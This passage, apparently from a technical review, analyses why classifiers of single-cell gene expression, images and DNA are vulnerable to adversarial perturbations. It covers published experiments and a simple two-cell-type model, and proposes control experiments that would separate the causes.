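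Suppose B cells and T cells are equally common, and a scaled marker gene averages 0.9 in B cells and −0.9 in T cells. Its usefulness is 0.9, and an attacker who can shift each gene by 0.2 can reduce that only to 0.7. Now take 100 genes that average 0.1 in B cells and −0.1 in T cells and vary independently within each cell type. Their sum, scaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 0.71. Shifting each of these genes by 0.2 toward the other type's average changes the usefulness to −0.71, so the sum indicates the wrong type as strongly as it indicated the right one, even though all 100 are signal genes.

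Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes with normally distributed noise. The best classifier for ordinary data weights each independent measurement by the difference between the classes divided by the noise variance. Suppose one measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and a second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, but the second gets ten times the weight. Adding the second measurement to the first raises accuracy from 84% to 92% and cuts the average cell's distance from the boundary from 1.0 to 0.2. In this model, learning a real difference between the classes can therefore make a classifier easier to fool. For a given total variance, the classifier is hardest to fool when the variance is the same in every direction.

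### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To show that real image networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on labels that look wrong to people:

1. They trained a first network on ordinary images.
2. They chose a new label for each training image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
3. They perturbed the image slightly, so that the first network gave it the new label. To a person, it still showed a dog.
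4. They trained a second network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
5. They tested the second network on unaltered images with the correct labels.

The table shows the accuracy in step 5 for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and for a simplified version of ImageNet. The new labels were either random or followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
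|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second network was trained on hardly any recognisable cats labelled "cat", but it could identify real cats. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. Patterns found only in the first network's training sample by chance would not have helped with new images.

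The version with random labels doesn't rule out learning from ordinary shapes. The perturbation might add a faint cat-like shape, and the second network could learn from it because the visible dog is unrelated to the random label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust cues of this kind explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed rule is a stricter test because the network learns from the visible dogs to label dogs as cats, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

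Rosenblatt and colleagues reached 99% accuracy with altered brain-connectivity data. A model can learn a planted pattern even if the pattern has nothing to do with the diagnosis, so testing on unaltered data is essential.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was accurate and fairly robust. When they built the set from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but barely robust. Robustness therefore depends on the features in the data as well as the training method.

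### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using such features. He trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. His attack pushed the target network's prediction towards a wrong label while keeping the other ten networks' predictions correct. He then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule.

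| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelling, true labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the target almost every time but rarely fooled another network. The second network also learned nothing about the true classes from them. It learned the visible rule instead and classified real dogs as cats, so its accuracy on the true labels was below chance.

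Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features. They also took the result as support for a link between features and transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network fools another. In their own experiments with five network architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the first network's perturbations.

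Transfer therefore suggests that two networks share a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is real, because networks trained on the same images can learn the same chance patterns. For cells, transfer would be better evidence if the two networks had been trained on cells from different donors.

Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every dataset has such features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, addresses a related problem that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. A useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one can meet the definition. For example, take the expression of MS4A1 plus 100 times the expression of a gene that is silent in every cell. On real cells, this sum is as useful as MS4A1 alone, but an attacker can reverse it by slightly raising the silent gene, which carries no signal. The relabelling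 experiment can separate signal from noise where the definition alone can't, because a network trained on changes to the silent gene would learn nothing about real B cells.

Nakkiran's last example has no fragile signal. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A neural network was robust after one pass through 10,000 training images, but after it was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost all test images.

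Later work has not settled the argument. On Kindermans and Staats's artificial task, most adversarial errors disappeared when the attack had to stay within the task's own images, which suggests that those errors did not depend on natural features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap and interfere. In a cell classifier, a gene could then affect the score for B cells only because the network's representation of it overlaps with that of a real marker. Its effect would reflect neither a chance pattern in the training cells nor a useful feature.

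### Chance patterns, fragile differences and markers

The image experiments show that "noise or signal" is too simple a question. A gene that an attack alters could be any of the following:

- A *chance pattern*: the gene differs between the types only in the training sample, so its weight should change or disappear when the network learns from other cells.
- A *fragile difference*: the gene really differs between the types, but so slightly that a small shift outweighs the difference.
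- An *established marker*: the gene differs strongly, and biologists already use it to identify the type, as they use MS4A1 for B cells.

A single attack can combine all three. FGSM shifts every gene with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, so the list of altered genes doesn't show which ones mattered. A gene's contribution to the fall in the margin is the size of its shift multiplied by its gradient. If 20 markers have gradients of 0.05 and 2,000 other genes have gradients of 0.002, the other genes together contribute four times as much as the markers under a uniform shift.

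A reproducible difference can also come from the laboratory. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that non-robust features are not just overfitted noise, and calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. Such artefacts could arise in the COVID-19 data that Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi used, where all the cells came from 19 patients and seven controls. If the laboratory processed the two groups differently, the resulting shift in gene expression would predict the diagnosis in every held-out cell from the same people. It would therefore qualify as a useful feature in the relabelling experiment, and only data from another laboratory would reveal the problem.

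### Four genes from adverSCarial

Fievet and colleagues name four genes that changed a cluster's label on their own, and check three of them against standard tests of differential expression. An adjusted p-value corrects for the number of genes tested, and researchers usually call a difference significant if this value is below 0.05.

| Gene | Classifier | Types concerned | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
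| RPS27 | SVM | Naive and memory CD4 T cells | 0.000017 |
| ACTB | CHETAH (hierarchy) | Memory and naive CD4 T cells | 0.000000003 |
| CAMKK2 | Neural network | CD8 T cells and FCGR3A+ monocytes | 0.21 |
| ICAM1 | scType (markers) | B cells and endothelial cells | not reported |

The evidence is too weak to confirm or rule out that the SVM and CHETAH responded to real differences and the neural network to noise, although the results first suggest this.

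RPS27 encodes part of the ribosome, which makes proteins, and ACTB encodes actin, part of the cell's skeleton. Nearly all cells express both, so neither is a typical marker of T-cell subtypes. Normalisation can create a statistically significant difference in such a gene. Suppose a naive cell yields 2,000 RNA molecules and a memory cell yields 2,400, with 20 from RPS27 in each. After normalisation to 10,000 molecules per cell, the log value of RPS27 is 4.62 in the naive cell and 4.43 in the memory cell. With enough cells, this difference becomes highly significant.

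The p-values are probably also too small. The PBMC3k labels come from clustering the cells by gene expression, so testing for expression differences between those clusters uses the same data twice. Even if the T cells formed a single population, dividing them by expression would create groups that differ "significantly" in the genes used to divide them. A fair test would take the labels from another source, such as surface proteins.

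The result for CAMKK2 does not prove that the network relied on noise. Seurat adjusts p-values by default with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one by the number of genes. If Fievet and colleagues used this correction with 13,714 genes, an adjusted p-value of 0.21 corresponds to an unadjusted p-value of about 0.000015. That would be strong evidence of a difference if CAMKK2 had been the only gene tested. A less strict correction would imply a larger unadjusted p-value.

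Strict corrections for multiple testing also miss many genes that carry signal. With 140 cells of each type, a Bonferroni-corrected test calls a gene significant only if the observed difference is at least about 0.55 standard deviations. It would detect a gene with a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about 2% of the time. Yet a classifier that combines 100 independent genes of this kind could label 93% of cells correctly. A network that combines thousands of genes may therefore use many real differences that a gene-by-gene test cannot confirm.

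CAMKK2 is a poor guide to what the network normally uses. Only implausibly large values changed the network's label in this survey, and at that size changing almost any gene would have had the same effect. Testing whether the network relies on noise would require comparing the genes with the largest gradients against randomly chosen genes with similar expression, in cells the network had not seen.

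The ICAM1 case is different because the weakness is scType's heavy reliance on a few markers. More training cells or cleaner counts would not necessarily remove that weakness.

The max-change attack gives similarly mixed results. For CD14+ monocytes, the genes that the attack had to leave unchanged included ten ribosomal genes. Eight of these, including RPL13A and RPS23, showed significant differences, while RPL29 and RPS11 did not. Ribosomal genes yield many molecules, which makes even small differences easier to detect, so the eight significant results may reflect abundance more than cell type. Fievet and colleagues suggest that genes found by attacks but missed by standard tests could reveal how a model works, and they recommend cross-checking any new signature.

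### How adversarial training changed the important genes

Sadria and colleagues found that adversarial training made their networks more accurate on perturbed cells. They also examined which genes the networks relied on before and after this training, using six methods that rank genes by their influence on a prediction, from simple gradients to SHAP values. These methods often disagree, so the team gave each gene a consensus score equal to the number of methods that ranked it among the most important genes for a cell type.

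The simulated data contained 65 planted key genes. A ranking that combined the 20 most important genes from each method recovered more of these planted genes after adversarial training in almost all cell types. This is the best evidence that adversarial training makes a cell-type network rely more on the genes that matter, because the simulation fixes the key genes in advance.

The simulated genes regulate one another, so a gene outside the list of 65 can still differ between cell types because a key gene controls it. A network that relies on such a gene uses real signal but scores badly in this test. A bad score therefore does not show that the original network used noise.

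The size of the perturbations also matters. If the budget of 1 to 1.2 is in standard deviations, only very strong markers can withstand it. With nine equally common cell types, a gene that is fully on in one type and off in the others differs by about 3.2 standard deviations. Each side is then 1.6 from a cutoff halfway between them, so the gene still separates the types after a shift of 1.2. A gene with a difference of 1 does not, although it is informative in ordinary cells. Adversarial training would therefore push the network away from both chance patterns and real differences that are too small to survive the perturbation, so the rise in recovered key genes doesn't show which of the two the network had used before.

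Most of the ranking methods also use gradients or local approximations, which can be erratic when a network's scores change sharply from one cell to the next. Adversarial training smooths the scores, so the rankings may improve even if the network uses many of the same genes as before. Sadria and colleagues suggest that the training constrains gradients to lie closer to the real data. They also warn that data noise, complex models and correlated genes can produce false markers.

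Sadria and colleagues listed the five most important genes for each of 14 cell types in the mouse hippocampus. They report that 50 of the 59 listed genes have a known key role in the relevant cell type or in neuronal development generally. They give this result only for the adversarially trained network, so it can't be compared with the original network.

The criterion is also loose, because all the cells came from a developing brain and many of the 3,001 genes in the table probably have some known role there. If 80% did, a random list of 59 genes would contain about 47 of them. The list for astrocytes, which support neurons, includes Gad2, a gene best known from inhibitory neurons. The list for microglia, the brain's immune cells, includes the neuronal gene Nrgn. Such genes can still help a classifier, because their absence rules out neurons, but they are not markers of the cell types they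 are listed under.

Sadria and colleagues use the same figure, 50 of 59, for the number of genes that their method found and differential expression missed, but their table marks only 18 genes that way. For astrocytes, half of the 100 most important genes were also in the top 100 by differential expression, and for endothelial cells about a third were. The overlap confirms that the network used known differences, but the other genes may carry subtle signal, be false positives or rank just below the cutoff.

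The results for the developing mouse pancreas are easier to interpret. The top genes include Gcg for alpha cells, Ins2 for beta cells, Sst for delta cells and Ghrl for epsilon cells, which encode the hormones that define these types. The robust network clearly relied on established markers there. Without the corresponding lists for the original network, we cannot tell how much of this reliance was new.

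### Turning other tissues into heart

An attack can produce realistic biological changes if it is designed to. Targonski, Shealy and colleagues (2019), in *Cellular State Transformations using Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a network that changes a tissue's gene expression until a classifier misclassifies it as a chosen target tissue. Targonski, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Cellular State Transformations Using Deep Learning for Precision Medicine Applications*, extended the method to kidney tumours. The data came from whole pieces of tissue, not single cells.

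The generator learned from a loss with four parts:

- The classifier should predict the target tissue.
- A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell the altered profile from a real one.
- The total change should be small in ℓ2.
- The altered profile should lie close to a random profile drawn from the target tissue's averages and correlations.

When the generator altered samples of 4,386 genes with heart muscle (the left ventricle) as the target, the classifier accepted every altered sample as heart. Targonski and colleagues then altered one sample from each of 53 tissues and listed the 20 genes whose expression the generator raised most in each. The 53 lists together contained only 85 different genes, whereas random lists would have contained about 940. Many of the 85 have known roles in muscle contraction and heart disease. The lists of genes that the generator lowered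 most contained 642 different genes, most of them related to the sample's original tissue.

These changes carry biological signal, but the loss almost guarantees this, because two of its four terms pull the profile towards real data and the target was the same in all 53 cases. Subtracting each tissue's average profile from the heart's would probably highlight many of the same genes without any classifier. The generator could also move a gene across its whole range. A brain sample altered this much may have the expression profile of heart muscle, in which case the classifier labels it correctly.

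Targonski and colleagues observed that adding the fourth part of the loss made the results much more biologically plausible. This suggests that without this constraint the generator could fool the classifier with less plausible changes, much as Nakkiran's attack could fool an image network without using useful features. They give no measurements for the version without this part, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

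The kidney results are less uniform. For six patients, the generator altered tumour profiles until they looked like healthy kidney. Targonski and colleagues compared the genes it altered most with those that differed significantly between 236 tumours and 61 healthy samples. Of the genes the generator raised, 64–85% agreed with the standard analysis, but only 14–39% of those it lowered did. If both analyses covered the same 18,368 genes, random choices would have agreed about 16% of the time for raised genes and 22% for lowered genes. The lowered genes therefore matched known tumour differences only slightly better than chance, and no better than chance for two patients.

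Targonski and colleagues attribute this to differences between patients' tumours, which is plausible because tumours vary a lot. But in one patient, the lowered genes included unusually many smell receptor genes, which have no obvious role in a kidney tumour. The method rescales every gene's values to between 0 and 1, so a few stray molecules from a nearly silent gene can look like a large change. Some of the supposedly patient-specific signal may therefore be measurement noise.

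### Attacks on models of DNA

The largest comparison for DNA is *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which tested four attacks and three defences on five models trained on large collections of DNA sequences. It used 26 datasets, covering tasks such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Luo and colleagues report that the attacks frequently targeted biologically significant regions, and they conclude that the models had learned meaningful features of the sequences.

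Overlap between the altered positions and functional regions counts against the idea that DNA models rely only on chance patterns. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of each sequence is functional. If functional regions cover 60% of a short sequence around a promoter, about 60% of randomly placed changes would also fall within them. The strength also depends on the attack. FIMBA, for example, starts with the features that most influence the prediction, so it shows which regions the model uses, but not that those regions are especially easy to exploit.

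Significant regions are also where a small change is most likely to alter the true class. If a change disables a promoter, a model that no longer classifies the sequence as a promoter is correct. Luo and colleagues note that changing a single letter of DNA can have substantial biological effects, but they count an attack as successful if the altered sequence stays close to the original and the prediction differs from the original label. Some successful attacks could therefore be correct predictions for sequences whose true class has changed, and identifying them would require laboratory measurements or reliable knowledge of the sequence.

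## How the causes combine and which experiments separate them

A single attack can draw on all three causes. It can slightly shift the values of thousands of genes, push a cell towards a similar type and exploit weights that the network fitted to noise. Existing attacks don't show how much each cause contributes, because the classifiers and datasets differed in several respects at once. A simple model shows how the causes strengthen one another and suggests which experiments would separate them.

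### A model with two cell types

This model is the reference's own calculation, not a published result. Suppose a table has d genes and two equally common cell types, A and B. Of these genes, k are signal genes, which average μ in type A and −μ in type B. The other d − k genes average 0 in both types. Every gene has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ.

The classifier multiplies each gene's value by a weight w, adds up the results and predicts type A if the sum is positive. Its weights are the average of n training cells, with the signs of the type B cells' values reversed. Schmidt and colleagues analysed the same rule for data in which every feature carries signal, whereas here most genes carry none.

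1. A signal gene's weight is close to μ, and any other gene's weight is close to 0. Each weight has a sampling error with a standard deviation of σ/√n.
2. The average cell's margin is the sum of μ × μ over the signal genes, or kμ².
3. A coordinated shift of ε in every gene lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The signal genes contribute kμ to this norm. The absolute value of a normal error averages √(2/π) standard deviations, so the other genes contribute (d − k)σ√(2/(πn)).
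4. Setting the fall equal to the margin gives the ℓ∞ budget that brings the average cell to the boundary:

ε* ≈ kμ² / (kμ + (d − k)σ√(2/(πn)))

The table uses 50 signal genes and a noise of 1.

| Genes (d) | Training cells (n) | μ | Margin | ‖w‖₁ | ε* | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | practically 100% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 206 | 0.24 | practically 100% |
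| 20,000 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 1,642 | 0.03 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 66 | 0.76 | practically 100% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 181 | 0.07 | 98.6% |

Accuracy depends on the margin divided by σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂² ≈ kμ² + dσ²/n. Accuracy stays above 98% in every row of the table, while the perturbation size needed to fool the classifier varies more than 30-fold.

If the weights were exact, the genes without signal would have zero weight, and ε* would equal μ for any number of genes. Extra genes therefore do harm in this model only because the classifier fits noise in them. With 2,000 genes and 100 training cells, the genes without signal account for 76% of the fall in the margin during an attack, and with 20,000 genes they account for 97%.

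More training cells reduce the harm, but the number needed rises steeply with the number of genes. To reach half the ideal budget, the classifier needs about 970 training cells for 2,000 genes and about 101,000 for 20,000 genes.

Fitted noise does more harm when the classes are similar. Halving μ would halve ε* if the weights were exact, but it cuts ε* by a factor of 3.5 when they are fitted to 2,000 genes in 100 training cells, because the signal weights shrink and the noise weights do not.

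Wrong labels have the same effect as a smaller training set. If a random share η of the labels is wrong, the signal weights shrink by a factor of 1 − 2η, which is equivalent to training on n(1 − 2η)² correctly labelled cells. With 10% wrong labels, 100 cells are equivalent to 64 correctly labelled ones, and ε* in the second row drops from 0.24 to 0.20. This classifier averages the training cells, so the model does not include the damage from fitting each wrong label exactly.

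The learning rule also affects how easily the classifier is fooled. With 100 training cells, the noise weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the classifier discarded every weight smaller than 0.5, it would remove almost all the noise weights and keep nearly all the signal weights. In the third row, ε* would return to about 1.00 without more training cells. A cutoff works less well when the signal is spread over many genes whose differences are close to the sampling error.

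### The same classifiers under other norms

Under an ℓ2 budget, the smallest change needed to misclassify the average cell is kμ²/‖w‖₂, which is 7.0 in the first row and 3.2 in the third. Using 400 times as many genes therefore reduces it only 2.2-fold, compared with 33-fold under the ℓ∞ budget. When σ is 1, this distance is also the number of standard deviations that determines ordinary accuracy, so in this model an ℓ2 attack provides little information that a large enough accuracy test would not.

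Counting the altered genes would not show the effect of the added noise. If the attacker can change each gene by up to 2, changing about 25 signal genes is enough to reduce the margin to zero in each of the first four rows, because every noise weight is smaller than the signal weights.

This may help to explain a disagreement in research on other kinds of data. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) selects features for security as well as accuracy, and measures a classifier's security by the smallest number of modifications needed to evade it, on average. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) dispute earlier claims that selecting fewer features weakens security. They found that attackers needed a greater relative distortion when the classifier used fewer features. Each position could be right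 for its own measure of an attack's size.

### What the model leaves out

Correlations between real genes affect accuracy and robustness differently. If the 50 signal genes in the first row had a correlation of 0.1 within each type, accuracy would fall to about 99.8%, but ε* would stay at 1.00. Correlations also create the low-variance directions in which a boundary can tilt towards the data.

The model has a flat boundary, but a neural network's can curve towards a cell, so the ratio of margin to gradient may overestimate the smallest change that alters the cell's classification. Real counts are also skewed, and some genes are much noisier than others.

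The model's most important omission is probably the random starting weights that a neural network has and the averaging rule lacks. Without them, the model excludes the growth in vulnerability with √d that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for untrained networks, so input dimension could increase a real network's vulnerability more than the model implies.

### Measurements and controls

Experiments on real cells would need to change one cause at a time and record three quantities for each test cell: the margin, the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, and the smallest ℓ∞ change that alters the label. The margin and gradient help identify the cause. Between the second and fifth rows of the table, for example, the margin drops by three quarters and the norm by only an eighth, which points to similarity. Between the first and third rows, only the norm changes. Two networks may scale their scores differently,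 so before comparing them, researchers should divide the margin and the norm by the standard deviation of each network's margins among unaltered cells.

The loss is a poor substitute for the margin. In image experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, test errors kept falling throughout training, but the cross-entropy loss on the same test images began to rise after about 40 passes through the data. They also found that training beyond the lowest training loss could improve accuracy but severely damaged robustness. Networks in a comparison should therefore train for the same number of updates, and researchers should repeat each condition from several random starting points.

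Every condition should use the same target cells. Vashagh and Vashagh did this when they varied the size of a cell's neighbourhood, the voting rule and the weight given to neighbours. They also included a neighbour weight of zero, at which the effect had to vanish. An equivalent check for a gene-expression attack would confirm that a budget of zero changes no labels and that a very large budget changes nearly all of them.

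A weak attack can make a network look robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work that broke defences that worked only by hiding the gradient from the attacker. The gradient can also disappear by accident. If a network is so confident that its top probability rounds to exactly 1, the loss gradient can become zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow. Training on more cells may make networks more confident, so a failed attack could be mistaken for evidence that the extra data stopped the network from fitting noise. Attacking the margin instead of the loss avoids this problem. Researchers should also restart PGD from several points, try perturbations made for another network and include an attack that needs no gradient.

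Comparing how easily classifiers are fooled requires measuring the smallest change that fools each one, not just the success rate at a single, large limit on the change. Targonski and colleagues attacked tissue classifiers that used between 36 and 4,386 genes, and succeeded on 99.8–100% of samples at every size. Their generator could move each gene across its whole range, and the target tissue also varied, so we cannot tell from these results whether the classifiers with more genes were easier to attack.

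The table gives the predictions for the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools the network. "Dimension" here means that extra inputs make the network easier to fool even if it has fitted no noise, for example through its starting weights.

| Experiment | If dimension is the main cause | If similarity is the main cause | If fitted noise is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add shuffled genes | Falls, even with many training cells | Hardly changes | Falls, but recovers with more training cells |
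| Add real genes | Falls as the list grows | Rises if the genes separate the types | Falls once new genes add little signal |
| Split a type into similar subtypes | Hardly changes | Falls, mostly through swaps between subtypes | Hardly changes if each type keeps as many cells |
| Thin the training counts | Hardly changes | Falls most for similar types | Falls for most types, but recovers with more cells |
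| Add training cells | Hardly changes | Levels off at a low value for similar types | Keeps rising after accuracy levels off |
| Flip labels at random | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Falls, perhaps with accuracy intact |

No published study appears to have run any of these experiments on gene-expression data and measured the smallest change that fooled the classifier. Several studies varied the same factors but recorded only how well the classifiers labelled unattacked cells.

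### Adding shuffled genes

The most direct test of dimension is to add genes that cannot carry signal. Researchers would take real genes that the classifier does not use and shuffle each gene's values across cells. Each added gene keeps its zeros and its skewed distribution but loses its connection to cell type. The original genes, the cells, the labels and the number of training updates stay the same.

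The shuffled genes should be added to the table after normalisation. Adding them as raw counts would raise each cell's total and so lower the normalised values of the original genes. Shuffling each gene separately also destroys the correlations among the added genes. A second version of the test could keep these correlations by moving all of one cell's added values to another cell together.

Either high input dimension or fitted noise could lower ε*, the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the test needs both small and large training sets to distinguish them. In the two-type model with 20,000 genes, ε* rises from 0.03 to 0.24 as the number of training cells grows from 100 to 10,000. If extra training cells did not change ε* in a real network, fitted noise would be an unlikely cause.

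Comparing gradients between networks could then show where the weight on the shuffled genes comes from. If networks trained on the same cells from different starting weights have similar gradients for these genes, but networks trained on different cells do not, the weight comes from chance patterns in the training sample. If the gradients differ even between networks trained on the same cells, the starting weights are the more likely source.

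No study of cell-type classifiers appears to have added shuffled genes to the input and then attacked the classifier. In the closest experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged photographs by copying pixels, which also adds inputs without adding information.

### Growing the list of real genes

Adding real genes is a less controlled test because they can add signal. In *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Abdelaal, Michielsen and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on nested lists of 100 to 19,791 genes from a mouse atlas with 55 cell types. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The linear SVM kept improving as the list grew, whereas scmapcell, which labels a cell according to its nearest neighbours, did best with short lists and then got worse. These results don't show how easy the classifiers were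 to fool.

An adversarial attack experiment with this design would need a control for the information in the added genes. For each gene list, researchers could train a second network with the values of each newly added gene shuffled across cells. Both networks would have the same number of inputs with the same distributions, so any difference in the smallest change that fools each network would come from the information in the added genes. Researchers should rank the genes using only the training cells, or the test cells will influence which genes the network receives.

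Removing genes after training tests how well a method works when inputs are missing, whereas the dimension explanation concerns classifiers trained on inputs of different sizes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Cell Type Annotation R Packages on Single-cell RNA-seq Data*, randomly reduced the 19,211 genes in one pancreas dataset to 15,000, 10,000 or 5,000 before labelling its cells using another dataset. Most methods performed worse as genes were removed, although Seurat and SingleR still performed well.

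Changing the gene list also changes what the budget means, because the same shift per gene adds up to a greater total distance when there are more genes. Researchers should therefore report both the shift per gene and the total distance. They should also keep the standard deviation used to scale each gene fixed, so that ε refers to the same change in expression in every condition.

### Merging and splitting cell types

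To vary how similar the classes are, researchers can use the same genes and expression values to train one network to recognise T cells as a single type and another to distinguish naive from memory T cells. If similarity is the main cause, T cells should be much easier to relabel after the split, mostly as the other subtype. The smallest change that switches a cell's label from T cell to B cell should stay about the same.

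Part of this effect follows by definition, because a swap between naive and memory cells cannot count as an error while both have the same label. The comparison therefore needs to separate changes within the T cells from changes to other types.

Abdelaal and colleagues tested three levels of labels on the same 12,832 cells from the mouse visual cortex. With three broad types, all the classifiers had a median F1 score above 0.99. With 92 types, an SVM that could leave uncertain cells unlabelled scored 0.981, but it left 19.8% of the cells unlabelled. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored only 0.130. These results fit the similarity explanation, but the average number of cells per type also fell from about 4,300 to 140, which makes it easier for a classifier to fit noise. An attack experiment should give every type the same number of training cells, whether the labels are broad or fine.

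The number of cell types matters less than how similar they are. Classifiers did worse on a blood cell dataset with 11 types than on the mouse cortex with 92 or the mouse atlas with 55. Abdelaal and colleagues attribute this to the higher correlations between the average profiles of the blood cell types.

The choice of cell types in the training data also affects a classifier's confidence in cells that have not changed. In another experiment by Abdelaal and colleagues, the training data contained two kinds of CD8 T cell but no CD4 T cells. The SVM left 76% of the CD4 T cells unlabelled, because two types were about equally good matches. When they removed one kind of CD8 T cell from the training data, this share fell to 11%. A large margin may therefore occur only because the analyst left the next-best matching type out of the training data.

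Simulated cells allow a cleaner test. Huang and colleagues simulated five cell types with 10,000 genes and 2,000 cells. The same genes differed between the types throughout, and only the size of the differences changed, which is equivalent to changing μ in the two-type model. All ten methods became less accurate as the types grew more similar, although SingleR and RPC stayed above 0.9 on all three measures. Attacking neural networks trained on these datasets would directly test how the smallest change that fools them depends on the similarity between types.

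Their test confounds the number of cell types with the number of cells per type. They raised the number of types from 10 to 50 but kept the total at 10,000 cells, so if all types were equally common, each would have shrunk from 1,000 cells to 200.

### Thinning the counts

Thinning keeps a random share of each cell's molecules, as if the laboratory had sequenced the cell less deeply. It makes measurements noisier and similar types harder to separate, so it tests two explanations at once. Researchers can partly separate them by thinning the training cells, the test cells or both:

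- If only the test cells are thinned, the network stays the same, and any change comes from the cells' new positions relative to the boundary.
- If only the training cells are thinned, the targets stay the same, and any change comes from what the network learned.

*A machine learning framework for scRNA-seq UMI threshold optimization* uses the first design, training classifiers on full-depth cells and testing them on cells thinned to between 0 and 4,000 molecules. The second design needs a check on ordinary accuracy, because normalised values change with depth, so a network trained on thinned cells may classify full-depth cells poorly.

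Thinning also reduces the number of molecules that a given change in log units represents. In the example B cell, raising a silent gene's log value by 1 takes the equivalent of about 0.84 molecules at full depth, but only about 0.08 after a tenfold reduction in depth. Reporting changes in molecules as well as log units would show this difference.

Existing tests suggest that classifiers tolerate large reductions in sequencing depth. In *A CD4+ T cell reference map delineates subtype-specific adaptation*, labels of T-cell subtypes were stable down to 30% of the original depth, or about 1,000 molecules per cell. Below that, most disagreements were between related subtypes, such as the effector and memory states of the same kind of T cell. *scMatch* reports recall of 92–99% for five of six sets of cells after a reduction from about two million reads per cell to 1,000. For the sixth set, recall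 was 79% and fell to 14% when the program ignored genes with a value of zero, so how a method treats zeros can matter more than depth.

Most errors under random thinning confuse related types, which supports the similarity explanation. Deliberate attacks may produce a different pattern of errors because they can change the input in directions that random sampling almost never does.

### Changing the number of training cells

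The most distinctive prediction of the noise explanation is that the smallest change that fools the classifier should keep increasing as the training set grows, even after accuracy has levelled off. To test this, the gene list and test cells should stay fixed, and each training set should be contained in the next larger one.

An experiment that adds more cells should also control the number of training updates. Fievet and colleagues set aside 20% of the cells and trained their network for 20 passes in batches of 32. With 900 cells, this gives about 460 updates. With 9,000 cells, the same settings would give 4,500, so a comparison would mix the effect of more data with that of longer training. The source of the added cells also matters, because only cells from new donors can remove chance patterns specific to one person.

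Abdelaal and colleagues reduced the mouse atlas from 45,469 cells to 463. For the SVM that could leave uncertain cells unlabelled, the median F1 score barely changed, from 0.994 to 0.993, but the share of unlabelled cells rose from 1.3% to 28.9%. Of the results on real cells, this comes closest to the predicted pattern, because the classifier's confidence kept improving with more data when its F1 score hardly did. But it isn't evidence of robustness, because a confidence score doesn't measure distance to the boundary, and the method for turning SVM scores into probabilities may itself work better with more cells.

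The attack study that came closest to varying sample size was by Sadria and colleagues, who removed most of the cells from three simulated cell types. They compared the networks before and after adversarial training, but did not report how the smallest change that fooled a network varied with the number of cells.

### Flipping labels

Researchers can add label noise by swapping the labels of randomly chosen training cells, which keeps the number of cells per type constant. They should measure accuracy against the correct labels and record how many wrong labels the network has fitted. If training stops early, the network may fit few wrong labels, and the experiment would then not test the effect of memorising them.

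The most informative comparison is between test cells classified by the same network, because the number of genes, the training set and the strength of the attack are then the same for all of them. Some correctly labelled test cells will have a mislabelled cell as their nearest training neighbour. If memorised errors make cells vulnerable, these test cells should be easier to fool than others of the same type whose nearest training neighbour is correctly labelled and whose margins were similar before the labels were flipped.

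Random label swaps should be one condition among several. Swapping labels only between similar subtypes, or mislabeling a whole cluster, would be closer to the mistakes analysts make.

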